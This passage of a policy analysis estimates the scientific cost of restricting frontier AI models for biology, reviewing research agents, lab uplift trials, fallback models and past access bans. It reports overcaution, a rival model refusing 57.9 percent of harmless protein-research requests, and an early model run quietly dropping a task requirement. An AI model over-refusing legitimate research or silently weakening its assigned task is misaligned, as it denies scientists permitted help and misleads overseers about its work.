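3. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might help, and ranked those too.
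4. Scientists tested the top five on retinal cells in dishes and uploaded the measurements.
5. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs. The scientists tested ten of them.

People did all the bench work and changed parts of the plan. For instance, they fed the cells fluorescent beads, which were easier to get than the retinal material Robin had suggested.

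Google's Co-Scientist relies more on debate between AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes one agent that proposes hypotheses, another that criticises them, and a third that runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and adjusting their ratings as in chess. Other agents combine and revise the winners. Most of the computing is used to check claims against papers and databases.

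Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset that a scientist already has. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data and searching the literature, then writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

A few systems also operate equipment. ChemAgents, the robotic chemist that runs on an open-weight model, carried out six multistep tasks that involved making and measuring compounds, and a seventh in a new laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats this as evidence that the robot can do prescribed tasks, but not as evidence that its products have been independently confirmed. The range of tasks is narrow in every system so far. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that these systems generally recombine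 procedures from their documentation or training data and cannot invent a new kind of measurement. They can still be useful, because much valuable laboratory work consists of applying known procedures to new samples.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the useful question about an AI research assistant or agent is which level of claim its validation supports. This table ranks the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest by how well it shows whether the AI made a difference.

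| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The system can carry out the task | ChemAgents making compounds |
| Recovery of a known answer | The system can reach a conclusion that experts also reached | Co-Scientist on antibiotic resistance |
| Experts checking the output | How often the system is right | Kosmos's reports |
| Bench test against an untreated sample | The idea works in a dish | Robin's eye drug |
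| Bench test against scientists' own choices | The AI's ideas did better than the alternative | Co-Scientist's liver drugs |
| Randomised trial | People get more done with the tool than without it | Beginners in a laboratory |

Only the last two kinds provide any information about the counterfactual. Even these do not measure g, because none of the examples compares a restricted model with the best permitted one.

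### Co-Scientist's drugs for liver scarring

The best comparison with a human scientist comes from work on liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in the control of genes might contribute to scarring. It suggested three types of protein to target with drugs. Gary Peltz, a Stanford geneticist on the team, chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, while drugs against Peltz's two targets had no effect.

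This comparison is very small. If two of the five targets worked and the AI had picked its three at random, it would still have picked both 30 percent of the time. Peltz's two choices also don't represent well everything a laboratory might have tried without AI. Three other drugs, which the team already knew could reduce scarring, worked in the same tests.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that the cancer drug vorinostat blocked 91 percent of a damage response that can drive scarring. In the paper, the 91 percent refers to changes in how cells pack their DNA, not the amount of scar tissue.

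The drugs may not have been new ideas either. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, quoted in Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, said they were "all well established to be antifibrotic". Google DeepMind says one of the two successful picks had appeared in only a handful of papers about liver fibrosis. Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case Co-Scientist saved researchers a search through a neglected part of the literature, and not having it would have delayed the finding until another scientist noticed the same papers.

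Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose which to test, and several of the drugs killed leukaemia cells in dishes. The tests compared treated cells with untreated cells, so they cannot show whether the experts would have chosen worse drugs without Co-Scientist.

### An answer that the scientists already had

In the most widely reported demonstration, researchers asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London had worked on the problem for years and had an unpublished answer. In Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says that his team gave the AI questions the team had already explored, and that the AI proposed the same hypothesis.

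Much of the team's time went into experiments that showed the hypothesis was right, and the AI did none of those, so headlines about years of work done in days compare two different things. If the AI had proposed the hypothesis first, the team would still have needed the experiments and would have saved only the time it spent on wrong ideas. The AI also had a head start, because its material included a 2023 paper by the same team and the pieces of the answer were already in print, though nobody had put them together.

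This kind of test is still useful because a model is unlikely to have memorised an unpublished answer. A match is therefore decent evidence that the system can reason its way to a good hypothesis, though a single match cannot show how often it does so.

### Robin's eye drug

Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. The preprint's abstract calls it "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration. In the experiment, retinal cells in a dish took up more beads over a few hours with ripasudil than with the solvent alone.

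The size of the increase depends on who did the analysis. Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin found an increase of 650 percent, while a human analysis found an increase of 75 percent. These figures would give a drug company very different ideas about what to test next. Analysts have to decide which cells count as intact and alive, and according to the paper, these choices vary between people and between Robin's own runs. A system that analyses its own suggestions therefore needs an outside check.

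The preprint states that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. That may be true, but the idea was close to published work. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that a closely related drug made human retinal cells engulf more material. Another paper, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had already reported tests of ripasudil on the same type of cell, as a treatment for inflammation that the paper linked to macular degeneration.

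*Nature* published both Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026, and they are among the year's strongest results for AI agents in biology. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, saw a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams say their drugs still need preclinical and clinical testing. It lists Gemini 2.0 as the model used in Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 as those used in Robin. All three models were available by spring 2025, so restricting the newest models of 2026 would not have prevented either result, although a newer model might have produced better ones.

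### Designed molecules and improved protocols

Stanford's Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents that hold meetings with each other and a human scientist, designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19. Two bound recent variants better than the nanobodies the agents started from. Mitchener and colleagues describe the designs as neutralising the virus, but the laboratory tests measured binding, which doesn't by itself stop an infection.

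OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had made a standard cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. Cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into bacteria so that they copy it. Scientists at the company Red Queen Bio ran the experiments and gave the results to the model, which then proposed further changes. The figure compares the improved procedure with the original. To estimate what the AI added, we would need to know how much a specialist or an older model could have improved the procedure in the same number of attempts.

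### How often Kosmos is right

Kosmos has a published error rate, which makes it unusual. Experts checked 102 statements from three reports, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. The percentages that Mitchener and colleagues give imply these counts:

| Kind of statement | Correct | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
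| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations are the least reliable statements, and they are what a scientist would most want from such a report. Because there were only 19 of them, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Errors also accumulate, so if a conclusion depends on three statements that each have a 79 percent chance of being correct, all three will be correct only about half the time.

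One run shows how an interpretation can go wrong. Kosmos received data on the chemistry of mouse brains that had been cooled to protect them from injury. It identified the same main pathway as the scientists who had collected the data, with almost identical numbers. It then tried to rule out a rival explanation with data from a single time point, which Mitchener and colleagues note would have required measurements over time. A scientist who knew the method would probably catch the mistake, but a newcomer to the field might not.

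### Language models as judges of ideas

Co-Scientist and Robin both rely on language models to decide which ideas are worth testing experimentally. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, give reasons to doubt the models' judgement. They had 26 models propose hypotheses for the puzzle in each of a set of preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate some of the hypotheses. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings.

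The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but AI judges scored nearly every idea somewhat above the middle of the scale. When the judges compared two hypotheses for novelty, they agreed with the scientists 53 to 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. That bias matters less in a system like Co-Scientist, where every competing idea comes from an AI.

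Models also rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. Human authors do this seldom enough, in 0.8 percent of papers, but every model did it less. Even when the authors had proposed that there was no effect, in 90.6 percent of cases none of the models did. (The title makes this sound like a complaint from the scientists, but the team found it with software that classified the hypotheses.)

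AI tournaments may still be useful despite this result. The judges in the study were older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most worked without the long debates and literature checks that Co-Scientist uses. Scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since Bao and colleagues found that people preferred ideas that resembled their own. Still, a laboratory that can test only a few candidates a year uses up one of those tests on each bad idea that a judge lets through.

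The study also suggests that better judgement may not require the most capable models. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on the scientists' ratings, and it beat the leading AI judges by up to 27 percent. Laboratories could keep using such a model even if the largest closed models were restricted.

### Two trials with beginners

The largest randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found no clear effect on its main measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could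 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received a protocol or a list of materials.

| Task | Completed with AI and internet | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
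| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

On the core tasks together, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95 percent confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62). This result rules out a very large benefit from AI, but little else. So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect a true doubling of the completion rate.

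Other results in the trial look somewhat better for AI. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, but it may provide none.

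The chat records help to explain the weak result. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that people learn by watching.

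A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looks more favourable. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the AI group and one of the others succeeded on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

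With five people in each group, this result gives almost no information about the size of the effect. If AI made no difference, luck alone would give the AI group at least three of the four first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck. The study's observations are more useful. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model didn't make that mistake, but some users found its answers so detailed that they slowed the work down.

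### Why beginners are a poor guide to experts

Both trials were designed to test whether AI could help an untrained person do something dangerous. How much science is lost to a restriction depends on how it affects trained scientists, who have different problems. Beginners lose cells to contamination, whereas an experienced biologist can keep cells alive but may not have time to read 400 papers or know how to analyse a new type of data.

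Experts could gain more or less than the beginners did. An expert would often notice that a DNA sequence was wrong before ordering it, and so could benefit from a model that misleads a beginner. But an expert already knows much of what the models told the beginners. The tasks were standard procedures with published instructions, whereas research often involves steps that have none.

The models have also changed since the trial. Hong and colleagues' participants mostly used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. A year later, Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5, partly because it had outperformed specialised protein software in the company's own tests. The effect on beginners could have changed less than the models have, because better knowledge may do little for somebody who can't hold a pipette properly. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, wants to repeat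 such studies regularly and suggests extending them to people with more training, such as PhD students.

### How much time scientists think they save

Most of the available numbers for experts are their own estimates. The best known is that one run of Kosmos does six months of a scientist's work. Seven academic groups working with Kosmos's developer estimated that the findings would have taken them an average of 6.14 months.

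Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate, of 4.1 months, by counting tasks. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months at 174 hours a month. This method measures how much work the system did, which can be very different from how much work it saved, because a scientist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. A specialist who knew which 100 papers to read and which 40 analyses to run would need 105 hours, or less than three weeks.

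The groups' own estimates avoid that problem because they concern findings rather than tasks. Some groups had already made the same discovery themselves, so they could base their estimates on experience. But they estimated the time needed to produce a finding and didn't subtract the time needed to identify the one-fifth of statements in a report that are false.

Climate scientists also estimated that AI sped up their work considerably. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) had 13 climate scientists write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents could collapse, using a Google tool that drafted text and found references. The scientists spent about 46.5 hours on it in total. Everyone who answered a survey afterwards reported working at least two to three times faster than usual, and 38 percent reported working at least seven times faster.

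These answers don't fit together well. The participants estimated that a comparable task would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies a speed-up of 2.1 to 4.3 times, but a sevenfold speed-up would imply a normal time of about 325 hours. The recorded time also leaves out any reading done outside the tool. No second group wrote the report without AI, and the scientists are among the paper's authors. AI may well have saved them time, since they kept most of what it drafted, but the survey can't show how much.

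People can be wrong about whether AI saved them time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

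The slowdown itself is weak evidence about biology, or about the coding tools of late 2026. The error in the developers' estimates is more worrying, because they were experts judging their own work right after doing it. Waiting for an answer and then correcting it may feel easier than writing the code. Opinions can also shift the other way. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

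In METR's follow-up with newer tools, developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR doesn't consider the result reliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The trial therefore probably missed some of the tasks where AI helps most. A trial with biologists would have the same problem if they depended on a model as much as the developers did.

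## What scientists lose relative to the tools they can still use

The factor g compares a restricted model with the best tool a scientist can still use, but most published results compare AI with unaided work. Suppose the restricted model makes a step R times as fast as unaided work, and the best substitute makes it S times as fast. Then g for that step is 1 − S/R. The next table uses R = 10 and invented values of S.

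| Speed with the best substitute (unaided work = 1) | Share of the step's output lost (g) |
|---|---|
| 1 (the substitute is useless) | 90% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 12 (the substitute is better) | −20% |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore compatible with almost any value of g below 90 percent.

### Five results for Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic published four results from its own staff's work on what Mythos 5 could do for biology. A fifth comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests it ran on the model before release. Only one of the five compares Mythos with the kind of model that biologists get instead.

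| Result | Compared with | Sample | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of drug design went about 10 times faster | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's protein designers |
| Strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets | Skilled human operators | 14 targets | Anthropic |
| Scientists preferred its hypotheses about 80 percent of the time | Opus-class models | Not stated | Anthropic's scientists, without knowing which model wrote which |
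| It trained a model that identifies matching cells across species better than a published one | A model published in *Science* | One project | Anthropic |
| Teams made a plan to protect rice from disease in 16 hours | An estimate of 40 to 95 working days without AI | Six teams | Outside experts |

The tenfold figure is the easiest to misuse. For the drug design steps that went faster, g would be 90 percent if Anthropic's designers had previously used Opus 4.8, but at most 90 percent if they had worked by hand. Anthropic doesn't say which baseline it used, how many projects the figure covers or which steps went faster.

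The rice exercise has a clear baseline, but it is unaided work. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The graders guessed that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, or about 580 hours, which would make the teams 36 times as fast. Experts' guesses of this kind can be badly wrong. No team did the exercise with Opus 4.8. If a team using that model had needed 20 hours, g would be 20 percent, however long the work would have taken by hand.

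In the study of 14 targets, Mythos worked alone with existing protein-design software. It chose where on the target a new protein should attach, ran the programs and recovered when they failed. Someone who loses Mythos still has those programs. A specialist who knows them would lose some time, so g could be small. A laboratory without such a specialist might drop the project, so g could be close to 1. Anthropic does not report how many targets Opus or the human operators would have solved. Anthropic was also still investigating the nine candidates, so some may fail.

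The hypotheses are the right comparison because Opus-class models are the ones that answer blocked questions. But a win rate measures how often one model does better and doesn't measure how much better it does. Its precision also depends on the number of comparisons. Eight wins out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from 44 to 97 percent, and 80 out of 100 with one from 71 to 87 percent. Anthropic says it has moved several of the hypotheses on to experiments, and that another laboratory's independent work supported one, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. It is impossible to turn the 80 percent into a value of g without knowing how many hypotheses failed, or how Opus's would have fared.

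### How a better fallback closed most of the gap

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* announced that Opus 5 would replace Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology questions. The system card for Opus 5 gives scores for all three models on the same tests:

| Test (score in percent) | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Data puzzles that human experts did not solve | 42.4 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
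| Gene activity mapped across a tissue slice | 66.6 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 58.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations on a protein | 40.0 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Designing proteins | 32.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Organic chemistry | 50.4 | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 59.6 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 62.3 | 68.1 | 78.4 |

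Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all nine tests, by an average of 5 points. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on eight of them and averaged 2 points higher across all nine. On these tests, a biologist whose question fell back to Opus 5 lost nothing, except when looking for mistakes in a protocol.

The change even covers the skill Anthropic cited in June to justify the block, which was Mythos 5's ability to predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a gene-therapy virus. Anthropic reports in the newer system card that Opus 5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on that task under every set of conditions it tried. Ordinary users may still not benefit, because Opus 5 has its own biology safeguards.

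Anthropic nevertheless maintains that Mythos 5 is the stronger model for long autonomous research tasks. Its main evidence is a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings, and both runs got stuck checking their own work. One dropped the requirement to distinguish the two targets and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered no designs and produced no output during its last eight hours.

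This suggests a large g for unattended projects, but three runs are very weak evidence. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos run a third of the time by chance. The released version of Opus 5 may also perform better than the early one, and a count of delivered designs doesn't show how many of them bind the right protein. Anthropic also had a reason to look for a gap, because it used this experiment to argue that Opus 5 falls below its risk threshold for new biological weapons and so could be released to the public with lighter safeguards than Fable 5.

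A second test gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic asked the models to design RNA sequences, eight times each. Opus 5's typical design was better than Mythos 5's when the models started from scratch, but Mythos 5 did slightly better on all but one measure when they could learn from graded reports of earlier attempts. Research consists largely of learning from earlier attempts, so the second version is probably closer to what a laboratory needs.

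A scientist who checked every hour would notice that Opus 5 had stopped producing designs and restart it, saving most of those eight hours. So after Opus 5 arrived, a reasonable estimate of g is about zero for short tasks with checkable answers and perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 for long, supervised tasks. For projects that run overnight unsupervised, g could be anywhere from zero to nearly 1.

The gap can also reopen when a new model is restricted. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that flagged life-science questions to the later Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 5. Because g rises with each new restricted model and falls with each new fallback, a single value for all of 2026 would be wrong for most of the year.

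### Rival companies' models

A fallback is the most convenient substitute, but it may not be the best. R&D World reported that Fable 5 scored 65 on a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57. These gaps are weak evidence of what biologists lose, because the index mixes many kinds of task and because an ordinary user of Fable 5 gets an Opus answer on blocked topics anyway.

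How much a rival model helps also depends on how often it refuses. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of harmless requests for help with protein research, and Gemini refused 3.8 percent. Suppose that an answer from GPT-5.5 is 95 percent as useful as one from the restricted model, and an answer from Gemini 85 percent (both figures are invented). After accounting for refusals, a scientist who uses only GPT-5.5 keeps 40 percent of the restricted model's value, and one who uses only Gemini keeps 82 percent. One who asks GPT-5.5 first and takes the refused questions to Gemini keeps about 87 percent if the two models' refusals are unrelated. In practice the figure would be lower, since filters at different companies probably react to the same alarming words.

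A virologist's best substitute for a restricted model may be a weaker model that answers their questions, so g also depends on what other developers restrict. If Anthropic alone blocks a topic, its users can switch to another company's model with a modest loss. If every leading company blocks the same topic, the best remaining tool is much worse, and the total loss is larger than the sum of the losses each block would cause alone.

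### Open-weight models and specialised software

Open-weight models put a limit on g, because nobody can switch off a model that a laboratory has already downloaded. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In ability, that was about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
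- An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret.

The last of these is the most relevant to research. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score. A scientist's own question is more like a secret one, because nobody has published the answer. But the analysis came out before the newest models, so the gap on secret tests may have narrowed.

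Scientists whose AI tools are four months behind lose four months of progress in those tools, which can be much less than four months of research. Suppose AI lets a laboratory do 1.3 times as much as it could without it, and this figure is rising by 0.1 a year. A tool from four months ago would let it do about 1.27 times as much, and g would be about 3 percent. If the figure were instead 3 and doubling every year, the older tool would let the laboratory do about 2.38 times as much, and g would be about 21 percent. The same lag therefore causes a larger loss as AI becomes more useful and improves faster.

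It's unclear whether the general lag holds for biology. SecureBio uses a gap of around four months when it argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little protection, but that figure is also for general capability. In the saponin case, two open-weight models earned better marks for a literature report than Opus 5 did, so the lag may already be close to zero for reading and summarising papers. The robotic chemist ChemAgents worked with a general open-weight model from 2024. Neither case involves the long, independent design work where Mythos 5 seems to lead and where a lag would do the most harm. Companies that build open-weight models may also put less effort into biology than into coding and mathematics, which have more customers.

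Specialised software fills part of the gap. Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 AI models for biology, nearly all of them released since September 2024. About half design proteins or small molecules. Developers published the code needed to run 58 percent of the models and the parameters of 23 percent, and kept only 3.8 percent behind a company's own interface. These percentages are approximate because a language model extracted most of the details from papers. The restrictions on Claude don't affect any of this software, but they remove an assistant that can choose among hundreds of programs and get them to work together. That loss matters most to scientists who can't do this themselves.

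### Countries where ChatGPT was unavailable

A few studies have looked at what people did when they lost access to a whole AI service. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and ran it on preprints in biology, medicine, computing and other fields. By August 2023 it flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. It wrongly flagged few preprints from before ChatGPT existed, at broadly similar rates for both groups of countries.

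In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when it had no major competitor, AI use didn't differ to a statistically significant degree between barred countries and those with access. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was 7.9 percentage points higher in the barred countries for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. Demand was probably higher in the barred countries to begin with, and the restriction didn't cause the extra use. More than 80 percent of their preprints came from China, where many scientists want help with English. To allow for that, the team compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and still found slightly higher use where OpenAI barred access. Demand may also differ within that group, so the restriction could have lowered use somewhat without the study detecting it.

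The study shows that many scientists got around the restriction. It doesn't show that they lost nothing, because it measured only whether ChatGPT had been used on an abstract. Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes, so a scientist with slow or unreliable access could do that and still be unable to use AI for months of data analysis. There may also have been little to lose, since Bao and colleagues found that preprints with signs of ChatGPT use got slightly more views than others by the same senior author, but not clearly more citations.

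Italy provides a cleaner test because its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT suddenly at the start of April 2023, and the service returned at the end of the month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, and found that Italian programmers' chance of releasing a finished version of some software fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. The effect appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

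This striking figure is out of date. In a new version that replaces the first, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used a larger sample of over 36,000 programmers, added Spain and changed the measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on output:

| Group in Italy | Change during the first four working days of the ban |
|---|---|
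| All programmers | No clear change in output, but they resolved about a third fewer reported problems |
| Less experienced | About 9 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes |
| More experienced | No clear change in output, and possibly fewer problems resolved |

The result for less experienced programmers would make g negative, perhaps because ChatGPT was giving them faulty code that took time to fix. But the study covers only four days before Easter, and programmers could still legally use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Many Italians also got around the ban. At most, the study shows that losing one 2023 chatbot for a few days did not greatly reduce programmers' output.

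These results carry over poorly to the biology restrictions of 2026. A country ban blocks users by location, so anyone who gets around it can use the whole service. A safety classifier screens every request, so a biologist who opens a second account or moves to another country faces the same block. A university laboratory also wouldn't want to risk its account, or its standing with the developer, by trying to defeat a biosecurity safeguard. An analyst therefore shouldn't reduce the blocked share e on the grounds that Chinese scientists kept using ChatGPT. The suspension of June 2026 resembles the bans more closely, but Anthropic turned the models off for everybody, so users had no way around it.

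The speed at which people adapt does carry over. Biologists in 2026 have far more legal substitutes than Italian programmers had and can switch to one in minutes, so a low g is plausible for writing, coding and literature searches. This reasoning doesn't apply to a task that only the restricted model can do.

### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3 is the clearest example of scientists replacing a restricted biology model. Unlike AlphaFold2, it predicts how a protein fits together with other kinds of molecule, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced it on 8 May 2024, but offered it only through a website with strict limits. Within about six months, scientists had two independent copies as well as the code for the original.

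| Date in 2024 | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | AlphaFold 3 website | Non-commercial use only, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules |
| 9 September | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | Free website that companies could use too; a downloadable version at first for non-commercial use, later for any use |
| 11 November | Code for AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial use only; academics could request the model's parameters |
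| Mid-November | Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT | Code and parameters free for any use, including commercial |

The copies were about as accurate as the original in their developers' own tests. On a standard set of proteins with small molecules attached, Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 put the small molecule in the right place 77 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. The MIT team also reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Matching AlphaFold 3 on one kind of test doesn't guarantee matching it on others, such as predicting how an antibody binds its target.

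The fixed list of small molecules was a serious obstacle for drug researchers, who mostly want to test new ones. For them, g may have been large in the summer of 2024. It then fell sharply in September, when Chai-1 came out, even though DeepMind had not yet changed its terms. If a company was barred for two years but a copy closed the gap after four months, assuming a constant g for the whole restriction would overstate the company's loss sixfold.

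Copying takes effort that g does not include. Two teams of skilled researchers spent months, and a lot of computing, rebuilding a model that already existed. Some of that work had other benefits, since Boltz-1 gave companies a model they could modify and use in commercial products, which DeepMind had not offered.

Scientists could not copy Mythos 5 as easily as AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 3's design in detail in *Nature*, and the most important training data came from the public archive of protein structures. Anthropic trains Claude on a proprietary mix of data. Epoch AI estimates that even the largest training runs for biology models use about a hundredth of the computing of a leading general model, so no university laboratory could train a direct copy. Biologists who want an equivalent of Mythos 5 depend on one of a few large companies building it and choosing not to restrict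 it.

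## From faster research steps to medicines and other results

Design is a small part of making a medicine, so a laboratory that designs molecules half as fast still produces more than half as many medicines. The pass-through, b, converts the loss at one step (g) into a loss of finished results. It can be close to zero if the restricted model mainly saved time, and close to one if the model mainly helped scientists choose better drugs.

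### Time saved on one step

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when one part gets faster. If that part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, of which 1.5 years are design work, so p is 0.125. If AI makes design 10 times as fast, the 1.5 years shrink to 0.15 and the total falls to 10.65 years, an overall speed-up of only 1.13 times. Even if design took no time, the other work would still take 10.5 years.

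We get b by comparing the restricted model with its substitute. Suppose the substitute makes design only 5 times as fast as it is by hand, so g is 50 percent. Design then takes 0.3 years instead of 0.15, and the total rises from 10.65 to 10.8 years. A team that develops one drug after another would finish 1.4 percent fewer drugs, so b is 1.4/50, or about 0.03. If scientists had to design by hand, g would be 90 percent, the team would finish 11 percent fewer drugs, and b would be 0.125. In both cases b is the share of the total time that design takes with the substitute (0.3 out of 10.8 years, or 1.5 out of 12). An analyst can therefore estimate b from a timetable of the work under the restriction.

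This shortcut assumes that the steps happen one after another. If chemists design the next molecule while they wait for test results on the last one, slower design may delay nothing, in which case b is zero. The shortcut also assumes that time limits the number of drugs. A company that can afford only two trials a year will run two however fast it designs molecules, although each drug may arrive sooner.

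AlphaFold2's record fits a low b. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, reports that work building on AlphaFold2 had only a moderate and mixed effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research, often no larger than that of other advances in structural biology. Hill and Stein likewise detected no increase in early drug research. Richardson suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that AlphaFold2 helps with only a narrow part of the work that leads to a drug.

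### Fewer failures

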